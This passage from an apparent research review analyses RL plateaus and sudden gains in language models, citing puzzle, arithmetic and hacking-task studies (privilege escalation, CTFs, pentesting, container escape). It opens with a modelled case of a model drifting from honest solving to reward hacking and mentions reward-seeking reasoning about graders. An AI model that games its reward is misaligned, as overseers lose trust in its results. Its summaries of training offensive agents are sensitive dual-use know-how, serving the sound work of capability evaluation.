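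Reward can also plateau well above zero, because training reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much more reward it earns than the model's average. Geodesic shows that when a policy gives each action its own parameter, the push on an action equals its advantage times the probability of sampling it. A common action with a fairly good reward can therefore outgrow a rare action with a better one. In Geodesic's example, an honest strategy solves 80% of coding tasks and a cheating strategy always earns the reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest strategy first, and the average reward settles near 0.8. Cheating then has an advantage of only about 0.2, but with enough further training the model switches to it anyway. In an evaluation, the rare strategy could instead be the more skilled one. A model might settle on a simple scanning routine that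 solves the easy hacking exercises, while a rarer method that would also solve the hard ones grows too slowly to notice.

Rare strategies don't always have to grow by themselves. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how one update changes the probability of a particular rollout i. Leaving out noise and a correction factor, the change is proportional to

π(i) · Σⱼ π(j) · K(i, j) · A(j),

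where A(j) is the advantage of rollout j and K(i, j) describes how strongly an update on j also moves i. If i gets help from no other rollout, the sum contains only its own probability, and the growth is proportional to π(i)², as in the one-parameter model. But the sum also includes rollouts on other tasks. If the model often succeeds at an easier task that needs some of the same steps, those successes push up the rare rollout as well.

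Easier tasks can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose they add a constant 0.01 to θ per unit of time, about as much as the hard task would add by itself at a 1% success rate. The time to go from 0.01% to 50% under plain policy gradient then falls from 10,017 units to about 470, because the success rate grows exponentially from the start. In practice the amount added won't stay constant, since a task contributes little once the model solves it every time.

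*Physics of RL* applies this idea to habits that help on many tasks. Its example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how a grader will score it. In simulations of a toy model, training on more varied tasks can make up for a habit's lower starting probability, provided that the habit gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks about as well as task-specific tricks do. The simulations rest on assumptions that the post calls strong and unrealistic. If the result holds for ordinary working habits, such as reading an error message before trying again, a model that would learn quickly from a broad set of tasks would take off later if trained on a narrow one.

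### Task length and the gaps between tasks

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, work out when easier tasks can help with harder ones. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result.) Their network is a single-layer transformer. It receives a starting state and a list of L moves, and must output the state they lead to. There are d possible states. The moves form a mathematical group, meaning that any two combine into another move, and their order matters.

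The network can already carry out any single move almost perfectly, and the part that does this stays fixed. Its attention layer, the part of a transformer that weighs different pieces of the input, has to learn which move to look up next. At the start, this layer gives every move in the list equal weight. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

Policy gradient provably learns the task for short lists. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is at most on the order of d^(−cL) for some positive constant c, ignoring smaller factors, so each additional move divides this limit by a fixed factor. If a model starts training only on lists this long, its first updates are practically zero.

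The model still earns some reward by luck during this time, because a random final state is correct with probability 1/d. In the one-parameter model any success would help, but here a lucky guess gives almost no information about which move the network should have looked up, so updates based on such guesses are close to random. To make progress, RL therefore needs successes that come from doing at least part of the task correctly. This matters more for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four answers scores 25%, than for CTF tasks, where the answer is a long random string that is practically impossible to guess.

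In the same network, SFT can learn lists longer than the critical length. At each step it shows the model the correct current state and asks for the next one, so the model is corrected at every step. Huang and colleagues prove that SFT learns lists of length up to a power of log d, with a number of updates that grows at most linearly with L. The one-parameter model showed the same contrast between linear growth for imitation and exponential growth for policy gradient, but this network has to learn a procedure.

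They then train the model with policy gradient on a mixture of task lengths, each R times the one before. A length counts as visible once the model solves 1% of its tasks and as mastered at 99%. The size of R determines what happens after the model masters a length.

- If R is large, the next length stays below 1% for a number of updates proportional to d^(C − 1), where C is a constant that sets the critical length. Then the score jumps to 99% comparatively quickly.
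- If R is a moderate constant, the wait is at most proportional to d^(CR/(C + R) − 1), which is much shorter, and the score moves from one length to the next without long interruptions.

For example, if C were 8, the wait would grow as d⁷ when the gaps are very large, at most as d³ when each length is eight times the last, and at most as d^0.6 when the lengths double. All three expressions are multiplied by the same additional factor.

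The delay comes from the attention layer. Attention that reliably picks the right move from a list of 10 can still be spread too thinly over a list of 1,000. If the gaps between list lengths are small, the model becomes fairly good at the next length while the current one still provides a strong gradient. If the gaps are large, its attention has to keep sharpening after its score on the short lists is already close to 100%. The short lists then provide only small updates, so the attention sharpens slowly, and the scores on both short and long lists stay flat until the model begins to succeed on the longer ones.

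These results describe growth rates as d becomes very large, so a developer can't use them to predict how many steps to wait. They also assume exact average gradients, without GRPO's sampling noise. A pretrained language model starts with much better guesses than equal attention to everything, which should make its plateaus shorter. But the network in the theory already has every single-step skill it needs, whereas an agent learning to attack real systems may also lack some of the individual techniques, which changing the mix of task lengths wouldn't teach it. Where an agent has the techniques and only fails to chain them together, the theory gives a reason to include exercises of intermediate length. Training could stall if it jumps from five-command exercises to fifty-command intrusions without exercises of ten and twenty-five commands in between.

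## Have such flat stretches and sudden rises been observed in language models?

When researchers trained language models by RL on tasks the models almost never solved, they saw some long plateaus followed by fast rises and others that lasted until training stopped. When a model already had some success, its average score usually rose from the start. All of this evidence comes from non-hazardous tasks in puzzles, mathematics and ordinary programming, where the model normally writes a single answer instead of acting over many turns.

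### A puzzle language that no model had seen

The clearest example is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DELTA, a benchmark that groups programming problems into families that need the same kind of solution. Several families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with its own syntax and wrote new puzzles for it, so models could not have learned the solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family, a program must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

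Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If it attempted all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. Its p0 could still be above zero, because a model with an average success rate of 1 in 4,300 would have a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 742 other puzzles from the family. Each step used 48 puzzles, with 16 rollouts per puzzle. They tried three ways of rewarding the model.

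- **Pass/fail reward.** A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training stagnated.
- **Partial credit.** A program earned the share of tests it passed. The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
- **Partial credit, then pass/fail.** After the switch to pass/fail, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Then it shot up to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

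Partial credit alone probably stalled because a program can earn it without coming close to a solution. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. But the partial-credit stage apparently made full solutions just common enough for the model to learn from the pass/fail reward. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, only about one step in 13 would include a success among its 768 rollouts.

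The 450 flat steps used about 346,000 rollouts. At the training speed Sun and colleagues report, those steps took about a day and a third on 16 H100 processors. A developer who stopped after one day would have recorded a score below 1% for a model that was about to master the task.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a word that originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later succeed on new ones. Before the rise, their model was failing on the training puzzles too, so the flat stretch more likely came from a shortage of successes, which makes policy-gradient updates tiny.

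### Repeat runs, a collapse and a failure

Three more runs followed the same pattern of a long plateau, a sudden rise and a levelling-off. One used Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, on the HAS puzzles. The other two used Qwen3-4B, one on a Manufactoria family called REGEX and the other on BouncingSim, in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. On BouncingSim the success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%.

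These repeats are weaker evidence than the original run. Qwen3-4B could already solve a few REGEX and BouncingSim problems, so those runs started from a low score rather than zero. The curves also show success on the problems used for training. In tests on new BouncingSim problems, the trained model solved 70–85% at the difficulty it had trained on, but fewer than 10% at the hard level.

In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. An evaluator who tested only the final version could have mistaken its poor performance for a lack of ability.

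On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose modestly and then levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method's success depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty. The run can't show which of the two was the obstacle, or whether more training would have helped.

Training on easier puzzles could replace the partial-credit stage, but only some of them worked. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families and then on either REGEX, which involves matching colour patterns, or COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers. Although REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, the model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX but stayed at a low score after training on COMPR. This is probably because HAS and REGEX both involve finding patterns.

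Sun and colleagues list a single random seed in their training settings, so the length of the plateau could easily differ in another run. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) advises researchers to treat a dramatic jump in one run as a hypothesis until they have repeated it with many seeds. That advice comes from experiments on a network with only 12,000 parameters, but it suits RL when successes are rare, because luck affects when the rise begins. The repeats make it unlikely that the jump was a fluke, but they are little help in predicting how long another plateau would last.

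### When every attempt earns zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in a star-shaped network. The model gets a list of the network's connections and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, the network has ten branches, each ten nodes long. They tried four RL methods on this version for up to 1,000 steps or 24 hours, and ran the two slowest about five times longer, but the success rate stayed at zero with all four. All four methods worked on a small version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success.

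Two of the methods were supposed to provide dense rewards. They score each step of an answer by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, which they estimate by having a model continue from that point. If every continuation fails, every step scores zero. By contrast, partial credit worked on the HAS puzzles because the tests could score a program that was still wrong. When Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models write the continuations for one of the methods, 50–60% of the steps got a non-zero score, but the model being trained ended up repeating characters and still solved nothing.

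Adding easier networks to the training data did work, with no change to the RL algorithm. Each mixture contained equal shares of the hard networks and the easier kinds.

| Easier networks in the mixture | Result on the hard networks |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | About 85% |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No improvement |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No improvement |
| All three kinds | The model learned the task |

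With two-branch networks, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With two-node branches, it learned to look up the answer directly, without searching. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A plot of this average would look like ordinary learning that had reached its limit.

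Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model only on the networks with five branches of five nodes, and it solved about 65% of the hard ones. Direct RL on the hard networks had produced four flat lines at zero, so those lines reflected the choice of training data more than any limit of the model.

People who train models do encounter such runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because every rollout in every group failed. It concludes that the model could not learn the task "even in principle". This is true of that set-up, but the star networks show that different training data can make a seemingly unlearnable task learnable.

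### Multiplication with small and large gaps

Huang and colleagues' theory predicts long plateaus when a training set has large gaps in difficulty, and they also tested this prediction on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO to multiply two numbers of equal length, rewarding only exact answers. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and every 25 steps they tested the model on 200 held-out problems of each length.

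When the smaller model trained only on three-digit numbers or only on four-digit numbers, its accuracy on that length passed 90% within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for the whole run. The larger model learned four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs, and some of this skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model on mixed lengths. The smaller model trained on either every length from 3 to 9 digits or only 3, 6 and 9, and the larger one on either 4, 6 and 10 digits or 4, 10 and 18. With the closely spaced lengths, accuracy rose in steps, improving sharply on each length soon after the model had made good progress on the one before. The models had some success even on the longest numbers. With the widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the middle length went through a long plateau,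 and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

The results support the prediction that large gaps delay learning. They don't confirm that a jump eventually comes on the hardest problems, because none came within 1,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also saw no jump when they trained a small artificial network on sequences of 5 and 35 moves. Its success on the longer sequences stayed near zero until training ended. The comparison for the larger model is also uneven, because 18-digit multiplication would be harder than 10-digit multiplication with any mixture. The smaller model gives a fairer test, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits.

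### Runs that rise from the start

Many RL runs show no plateau. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours on RL, mostly on mathematics, and found that their S-shaped formula described the stable runs well. For their longest run, of 100,000 processor-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the scores in the second half.

Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 processor-hours out of the fit, which is about 1,000 steps or one pass through the training problems, mainly because less stable methods often behaved erratically early on. They report that the average reward rose quickly and almost in a straight line during this time, which suggests that the omission did not conceal a plateau. When they fitted the first half of the longest run, the estimated ceiling was 0.645 with or without the early part.

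Before RL, Khatri and colleagues trained the model in these runs with SFT on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning. The reward climbed from the first steps, which means the model was already solving many of the problems. These runs therefore don't contradict DELTA, where the model started with practically no successes. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on agentic tasks to future work.

An average over many problems can rise smoothly even if every problem has a plateau and a sudden takeoff. Suppose the initial success rates in a test are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.001%. In the one-parameter model of policy gradient, a problem with initial success rate p0 takes off after about 1/p0 units of training. A quarter of the problems then take off between 10 and 100 units, another quarter between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The average score rises by about 25 percentage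 points with each tenfold increase in training, while the hardest problems stay flat for nearly 100,000 units. A smooth average over a broad benchmark is therefore little reassurance about a single dangerous skill, which may be among the problems that haven't taken off yet.

### Does RL add skills or only sharpen them?

The plateaus are relevant to a wider dispute over whether RL can teach a language model anything it couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds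 of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could produce this result in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution. They also found that the original models assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Distillation, which is SFT on the outputs of a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

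*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives this side some support with evidence from inside the network. It finds that RL improved arithmetic by changing which outputs the model is most likely to produce, and left the internal signs of reasoning errors largely unchanged. Models see a great deal of arithmetic in pretraining, so the finding may not carry over to an unfamiliar skill.

The other side cites ProRL, an unusually long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues report that the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 processor-hours, and that it found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes lasting expansion of the model's abilities on some difficult tasks and plateaus on others. ProRL trained on a broad mix of tasks, so it is hard to say which of them taught the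 model a new strategy. DELTA is clearer evidence because it tracks performance on one family of unfamiliar puzzles, from no successes to near mastery.

A falling pass@k is not conclusive, because *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that it can result from further training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, its average pass@1 on two benchmarks went from 37.3% after five passes through the data to 37.7% after twenty, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

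A model can still be gaining skills during such a fall. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Part of this change must be chance, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 256 fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so the updates could only push it away from wrong answers. Its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the original model's.

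Cheng and colleagues found that RL slightly lowered a Qwen model's pass@1024 on competition mathematics but raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle the model had rarely solved before, although the RL training contained only mathematics. On a sample of 240 questions, the trained model used fewer strategies per question, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy the original model used 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

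A language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so in the strictest sense RL never adds anything new. Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare a solution must be before training for people to call it new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) separates three effects of training that a single reward mixes together: keeping rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent and finding new ones. Ordinary RL mostly makes reliable solutions more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can let a model solve those on which ordinary RL stalls. The results on HAS puzzles and star networks fit that view.

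If the sharpening view is right, RL will probably leave a model that scores zero at zero when its correct solutions are rare enough. A developer could then estimate the limit of RL by sampling the original model many times. But 128 attempts per task would be far too few, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 128 about 99% of the time, and sharpening alone could still make it succeed reliably. The sharpening view also doesn't rule out learning by imitation, since Yue and colleagues found that distillation could add abilities that RL did not.

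If the discovery view is right, zero successes before training are even weaker evidence that the model can't learn the task, because RL with partial credit or well-chosen easier tasks may get it started. A flat curve from pass/fail RL on the hard task alone would also be weak evidence. PREPEND shows that such help doesn't always work, so a developer who still sees zero successes after trying several kinds of help has stronger evidence of inability than one who ran pass/fail RL once.

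## What have the two methods produced on hacking tasks?

SFT and RL have both raised small models' scores on hacking exercises, and none of the studies below shows a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. But this is weak evidence that such curves don't occur in hacking, because the models usually had some success before RL began, and the researchers chose easy exercises or gave credit for partial progress.

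Four studies trained open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using GRPO or a close variant for the RL. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann and colleagues) deals with Linux privilege escalation, in which an agent with an ordinary account on a computer has to gain full control of it. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find strings hidden in Linux systems. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used code-breaking puzzles. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for penetration testing, an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

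| Study | Success before RL | What earned reward in RL | Course of training | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues | 76%, after SFT | Full control, with small adjustments | Held-out success peaked between steps 200 and 400, then fell | 40.8% untrained, 79.2% after SFT, 93.3% after RL |
| Bradway and colleagues, no warm start | 11.6% | Each of eight strings, minus turns used | Reward never rose above +1.45 | 27.6% |
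| Bradway and colleagues, warm start | No figure | The same | Reward peaked at +27.0 | 43.6% |
| Muzsai and colleagues | About 10% | The right string, plus working code and correct format | Success rose gradually to about 30% | 88–90% with eight attempts |
| Kong and colleagues | 3.0% with three attempts | The right string, plus valid commands | No curve published | 24.2% with three attempts |

The results in the last column aren't comparable across studies, because the tasks and numbers of attempts differ. Each RL result comes from a single reported run, whereas Normann and colleagues repeated their SFT with three random seeds, and the scores varied by less than a percentage point around 76%.

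### How much each method added

Normann and colleagues tested their models on 12 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. An attempt could last 20 rounds, where a round is one response from the model together with the commands it issues. The untrained model, Qwen3 4B, succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts. After SFT on 2,000 demonstrations from a much larger model it succeeded in 95, and after RL in 112. (He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, list 95.8% for this work, which comes from an earlier version. The current figure is 93.3%.)

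SFT raised the success rate by 38 percentage points and RL raised it by another 14, but RL had far fewer failures left to eliminate. SFT eliminated 46 of the untrained model's 71 failures (65%), and RL eliminated 17 of the remaining 25 (68%).

Normann and colleagues used SFT as a warm start and did not run RL on the untrained model, which already had a 40.8% success rate. If it had that rate on every task, about 98% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would have plenty to learn from. But there are probably some scenarios that the untrained model almost never solves, and RL alone might have stalled on those.

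The choice of demonstrations mattered more than the RL stage. On new practice systems similar to the training ones, the model scored 73.2% after learning from demonstrations by a teacher that had found the solutions itself, with its full reasoning included. It scored 51.4% after learning from the same number of demonstrations by a teacher that had seen the solutions, with its reasoning removed. An evaluator who tried only the weaker set would have underestimated the score imitation could reach by about 22 points.

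The starting score also depended on the instructions. The untrained model succeeded in 42.1% of attempts with a detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one. The SFT model scored between 75.8% and 80.8% with all the prompts tested. The same training therefore appears to add 39 points under the detailed prompt and 54 under the minimal one.

Of the four groups, only Kong and colleagues trained the same starting model separately by SFT and by RL. They collected more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice attacks and split them into about 14,000 steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in four ways and tested it on two sets of exercises. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

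| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| RL on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| RL on live CTF exercises | 3 | 4 |
| RL on the walkthroughs, then on live exercises | 8 | 6 |

SFT did not help here, and the share of subtasks the model completed fell from 29.7% to 23.7% on AutoPenBench and from 28.4% to 20.0% on Cybench. This is weak evidence that RL is the better method, because models trained with either kind of RL alone solved only one or two more tasks per test than the SFT model.

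RL on the walkthroughs is also partly imitation. For each step of a walkthrough, the model proposed four continuations, and those closest to the expert's command earned the most reward. The model therefore got a signal at every step and never had to complete an attack by itself, so this stage avoided sparse rewards.

SFT's failure is surprising, given the gains it produced for Normann and colleagues and in the CTF-Dojo study. The quality of the demonstrations may explain the difference. The walkthroughs recorded commands and their results but not what the expert was thinking, so Kong and colleagues had another model write plausible thoughts afterwards, whereas Normann and colleagues could use their teacher's own reasoning. RL on the same walkthroughs and on live exercises raised the number of tasks the model solved from one to eight, so an evaluator who concluded from the flat SFT result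 that the model couldn't learn would have been wrong.

Neither of the two 2026 studies compares SFT alone with RL alone, because Normann et al. have no model trained by RL alone and Bradway et al. have none trained by SFT alone. He et al. list further systems that use one or both methods, including Penetron, which combines SFT with GRPO.

### A nearly flat reward curve that hid a gain

Bradway and colleagues built a generator that uses 155 techniques to hide strings in fresh Linux systems. They put eight strings in each training system so that the agent would be rewarded more often. An agent with an 11.6% chance of finding any given string could find at least one of the eight in up to 63% of attempts, if the chances were independent and it had enough time.

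Two reinforcement learning runs trained Qwen3-8B with the same settings, each for 40 batches of 64 rollouts. The first started from the original model, and the second started after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 492 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The second run's average reward peaked at +27.0, or about 2.4 strings per attempt, while the first run's never passed +1.45.

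RL without a warm start more than doubled the model's success rate on new systems, although someone who saw only its nearly flat curve would probably conclude that it had failed. Bradway and colleagues tested the models on 225 new systems, each containing one string, and hid the strings using 15 techniques that they had kept out of RL. The untrained model found 26 of the strings (11.6%), the model trained without a warm start found 62 (27.6%), and the warm-started one found 98 (43.6%).

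The reward formula explains part of the mismatch. An attempt earned 15 points for each string and lost one point for each turn used and each wrong answer. Attempts were limited to 18 turns.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds nothing in 18 turns | −18 |
| Gives up after one turn | −1 |
| Finds one string in 16 turns | −1 |
| Finds two strings in 18 turns | +12 |

An average near zero can therefore mean that the agent typically finds one string or that it gives up at once. If the agent always used 18 turns, its peak of +1.45 would mean it found about 1.3 of the eight strings. That is a poor result in training, but the test counted finding just one string as a full success.

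The training tasks also changed as the model learned. The software kept a pool of 50 techniques, and after each batch it replaced the 15 that the model solved most often with ones the model had tried less. This could keep the average reward level even as the model's skill grew. The results don't show how much of the flatness came from this rotation and how much from the penalty for turns.

The warm start's 16-point advantage is also hard to interpret. Bradway and colleagues describe the SFT as a way to teach the model the exercise format, but without a test of the model after SFT alone, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from SFT itself. The demonstrations came from Haiku's attempts at the same library of techniques. If they included any of the 15 test techniques, the comparison was unfair in the warm-started model's favor.

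A combined reward can also mislead by rising when the skill of interest hardly changes. In the code-breaking study, Muzsai and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B with 1.0 for the correct string, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for the right answer format. The model could therefore earn 0.8 on a problem without finding the correct string.

The parts of this reward improved at different speeds. The share of attempts with working code rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The share with correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80%, mostly in the first 50. The share of solved puzzles rose from about 10% to 30%, gradually and with a lot of variation, over all 251 steps. Much of the early rise in reward therefore came from working code and correct formatting. Over the whole run, the average reward rose from about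 0.6 to 0.9, and solved puzzles accounted for about 0.2 of that increase.

### Training with hints

A hint makes an early success more likely, so it can partly replace a warm start without requiring any demonstrations. Muzsai and colleagues compared a run with hints, one without them, and one in which they withdrew the hints after 130 of the 251 steps. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in eight attempts. For the code-breaking puzzles, it also gives the share each model solved at least five times.

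| Training | Puzzles, at least once | Puzzles, at least five times | picoCTF, at least once | Multiple choice, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | 90% | 14% | 18% | 4% |
| Without hints | 88% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| Hints withdrawn | 90% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

Hints raised the reward during training but barely changed how many puzzles the model could solve at least once. The model trained without hints solved more puzzles reliably. Muzsai and colleagues suggest that a model trained with hints may come to depend on them. The test had at most 50 puzzles, though, so the gap between 14% and 24% is at most five puzzles. Each kind of training was also run only once.

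The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. The study reports the untrained model's score as 35% in one place and 10% in another. The 10% comes from a test that mixed easy, medium and hard puzzles, while the trained models' scores are for easy ones.

On picoCTF, a public set of 120 varied challenges, both runs that used hints did better than the run without them. The multiple-choice gain from withdrawing hints probably has little to do with cryptography. The questions offered four to eight answers, so random guessing would get most of them right at least once in eight attempts. A score of 3% or 4% suggests that the model rarely gave a usable answer. Withdrawing the hints may have made the model better at handling an unfamiliar question format.

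### Gains that did not carry over

Normann and colleagues ran RL for 1,000 steps with each of four versions of the reward. Every 100 steps, they tested the model with 100 attempts at new practice systems. All four versions rewarded full control of the computer, and three added a bonus for using few rounds, little time, or both.

| Reward | Best held-out success | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
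| Full control only | 88% (step 200) | 83% |
| With a bonus for few rounds | 90% (step 400) | 75% |
| With a bonus for little time | 90% (step 300) | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% (step 200) | 79% |

Success on the training systems stayed high throughout, so Normann and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which a model becomes too specialised in its training examples. Some of the decline is probably due to chance. A score based on 100 attempts is noisy, and the best of ten such scores tends to be about 5 points above the model's true success rate. Chance could therefore explain the drops of 3 and 5 points, but it is unlikely to explain the drop of 15.

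The largest drop came with the bonus for using few rounds, which may have taught the model a shortcut. Agents trained with it often tried familiar attacks in their first round, before looking for evidence that the system was vulnerable to them. An evaluator who trained this version for a fixed 1,000 steps and tested only the final model would have recorded 75% instead of 90%, and could not have detected the problem from the training curve.

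The final model, from step 300 of the run with the time bonus, succeeded in all 110 attempts at 11 of the 12 benchmark scenarios. Its training had covered the general type of weakness in ten of them, although details such as passwords and file names were new. The remaining scenario involves breaking out of a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. Normann and colleagues had deliberately left this type out of training, and the model succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts, compared with none for the SFT model.

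In every failed attempt, the agent noticed the relevant weakness but couldn't complete the attack, and tripling the number of rounds brought only one more success. Gemma 4 31B, a model nearly eight times larger, succeeded in all ten attempts without any of this training. Normann and colleagues therefore suspect that the small model lacked knowledge from pretraining. A few demonstrations of this kind of attack might also have been enough, but they didn't test that. The small model's near-perfect scores on the types of attack it was trained on didn't indicate how it would do on the type left out.

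The two trained models in *unix-ctf* ranked in the opposite order when Bradway and colleagues tested them on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 public challenges. The warm-started model solved 23, the same number as the untrained model, while the model whose reward had barely changed during training solved 32. Its largest gain was in forensics, which involves searching files for concealed data. It solved 6 of the 15 forensics challenges, up from 1.

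The reversal could be partly luck. The model trained without a warm start solved 17 challenges that the untrained model had failed, but failed 8 that the untrained model had solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The warm-started model's total did not change, but it gained 11 challenges and lost 11 others. Bradway and colleagues ran only one attempt per challenge, so some of these changes would probably occur even if they tested the same model twice.

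A small sample had exaggerated the benefit of warm-starting once before. In an early test of one hiding technique, the untrained model succeeded in 1 of 8 attempts, which made the warm-started model appear to succeed five times as often. With 30 attempts, the untrained model succeeded in 8 and the warm-started model in 20, or two and a half times as often.

Public challenges are also a weaker test because models may have seen the answers in pretraining. He and colleagues describe a comparison of one agent on public challenges and in live competitions. It found 71 cases in which an agent recalled a string instead of solving the task, and excluding them lowered the average success rate by 29%. If an untrained model's score includes remembered answers, it overstates the model's starting skill, and RL may appear to add less than it does.

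### Why none of these runs shows a takeoff

The models' initial success rates explain most of the difference from the puzzle experiments. In the one-parameter model of policy gradient, a task with an initial success rate of 0.01% needs about 10,000 units of training to reach 50%, but a task that starts at 10% needs only about 13. Muzsai and colleagues' model started at about 10%, and Normann and colleagues' model started RL at 76%, so neither faced a long delay on the average task.

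The researchers had also removed tasks on which a plateau was likely. Muzsai and colleagues included harder puzzles in early experiments, but the models solved them too rarely to learn how, so they learned only to earn the rewards for format and working code. The researchers then trained only on easy puzzles. Those early runs are the closest these studies come to a plateau in solving skill, but the researchers did not continue the runs to see whether a takeoff would follow. Other groups may have dropped stalled runs without mentioning them, so published curves probably make RL on hacking tasks look smoother than it is.

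Partial credit has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found that 100 steps of partial credit led to faster and steadier progress in their puzzle language, even when the model already had a little success. Without it, the model improved slowly and sometimes got worse. In security, *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to plan how to reproduce known software flaws, using graded milestones as rewards. Bradway and colleagues' eight strings serve the same purpose.

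Such credit can also distract a model from the real goal. In the live exercises that Kong and colleagues used, each valid command earned 0.1 and finding the hidden string earned 1.0. An attempt had room for at most eight commands, so a model could earn 0.8 with valid but useless ones.

RL with a pass/fail reward can produce steady gains if the model starts with enough skill. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL on two much larger models, with 310 billion and about a trillion parameters. About 4% of the training tasks were in security. In these tasks, the agent had to produce an input that triggers a specific known flaw in a program, and a rule-based check decided whether the input had triggered that flaw or a different one. Xiaomi reports that both models improved steadily on its own security benchmark.

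Before RL, these models had seen many examples of agents at work and then gone through a short round of SFT. Xiaomi also discarded every group in which all rollouts failed or all succeeded, as DAPO does. Some tasks could still have stayed at zero despite the steady average.

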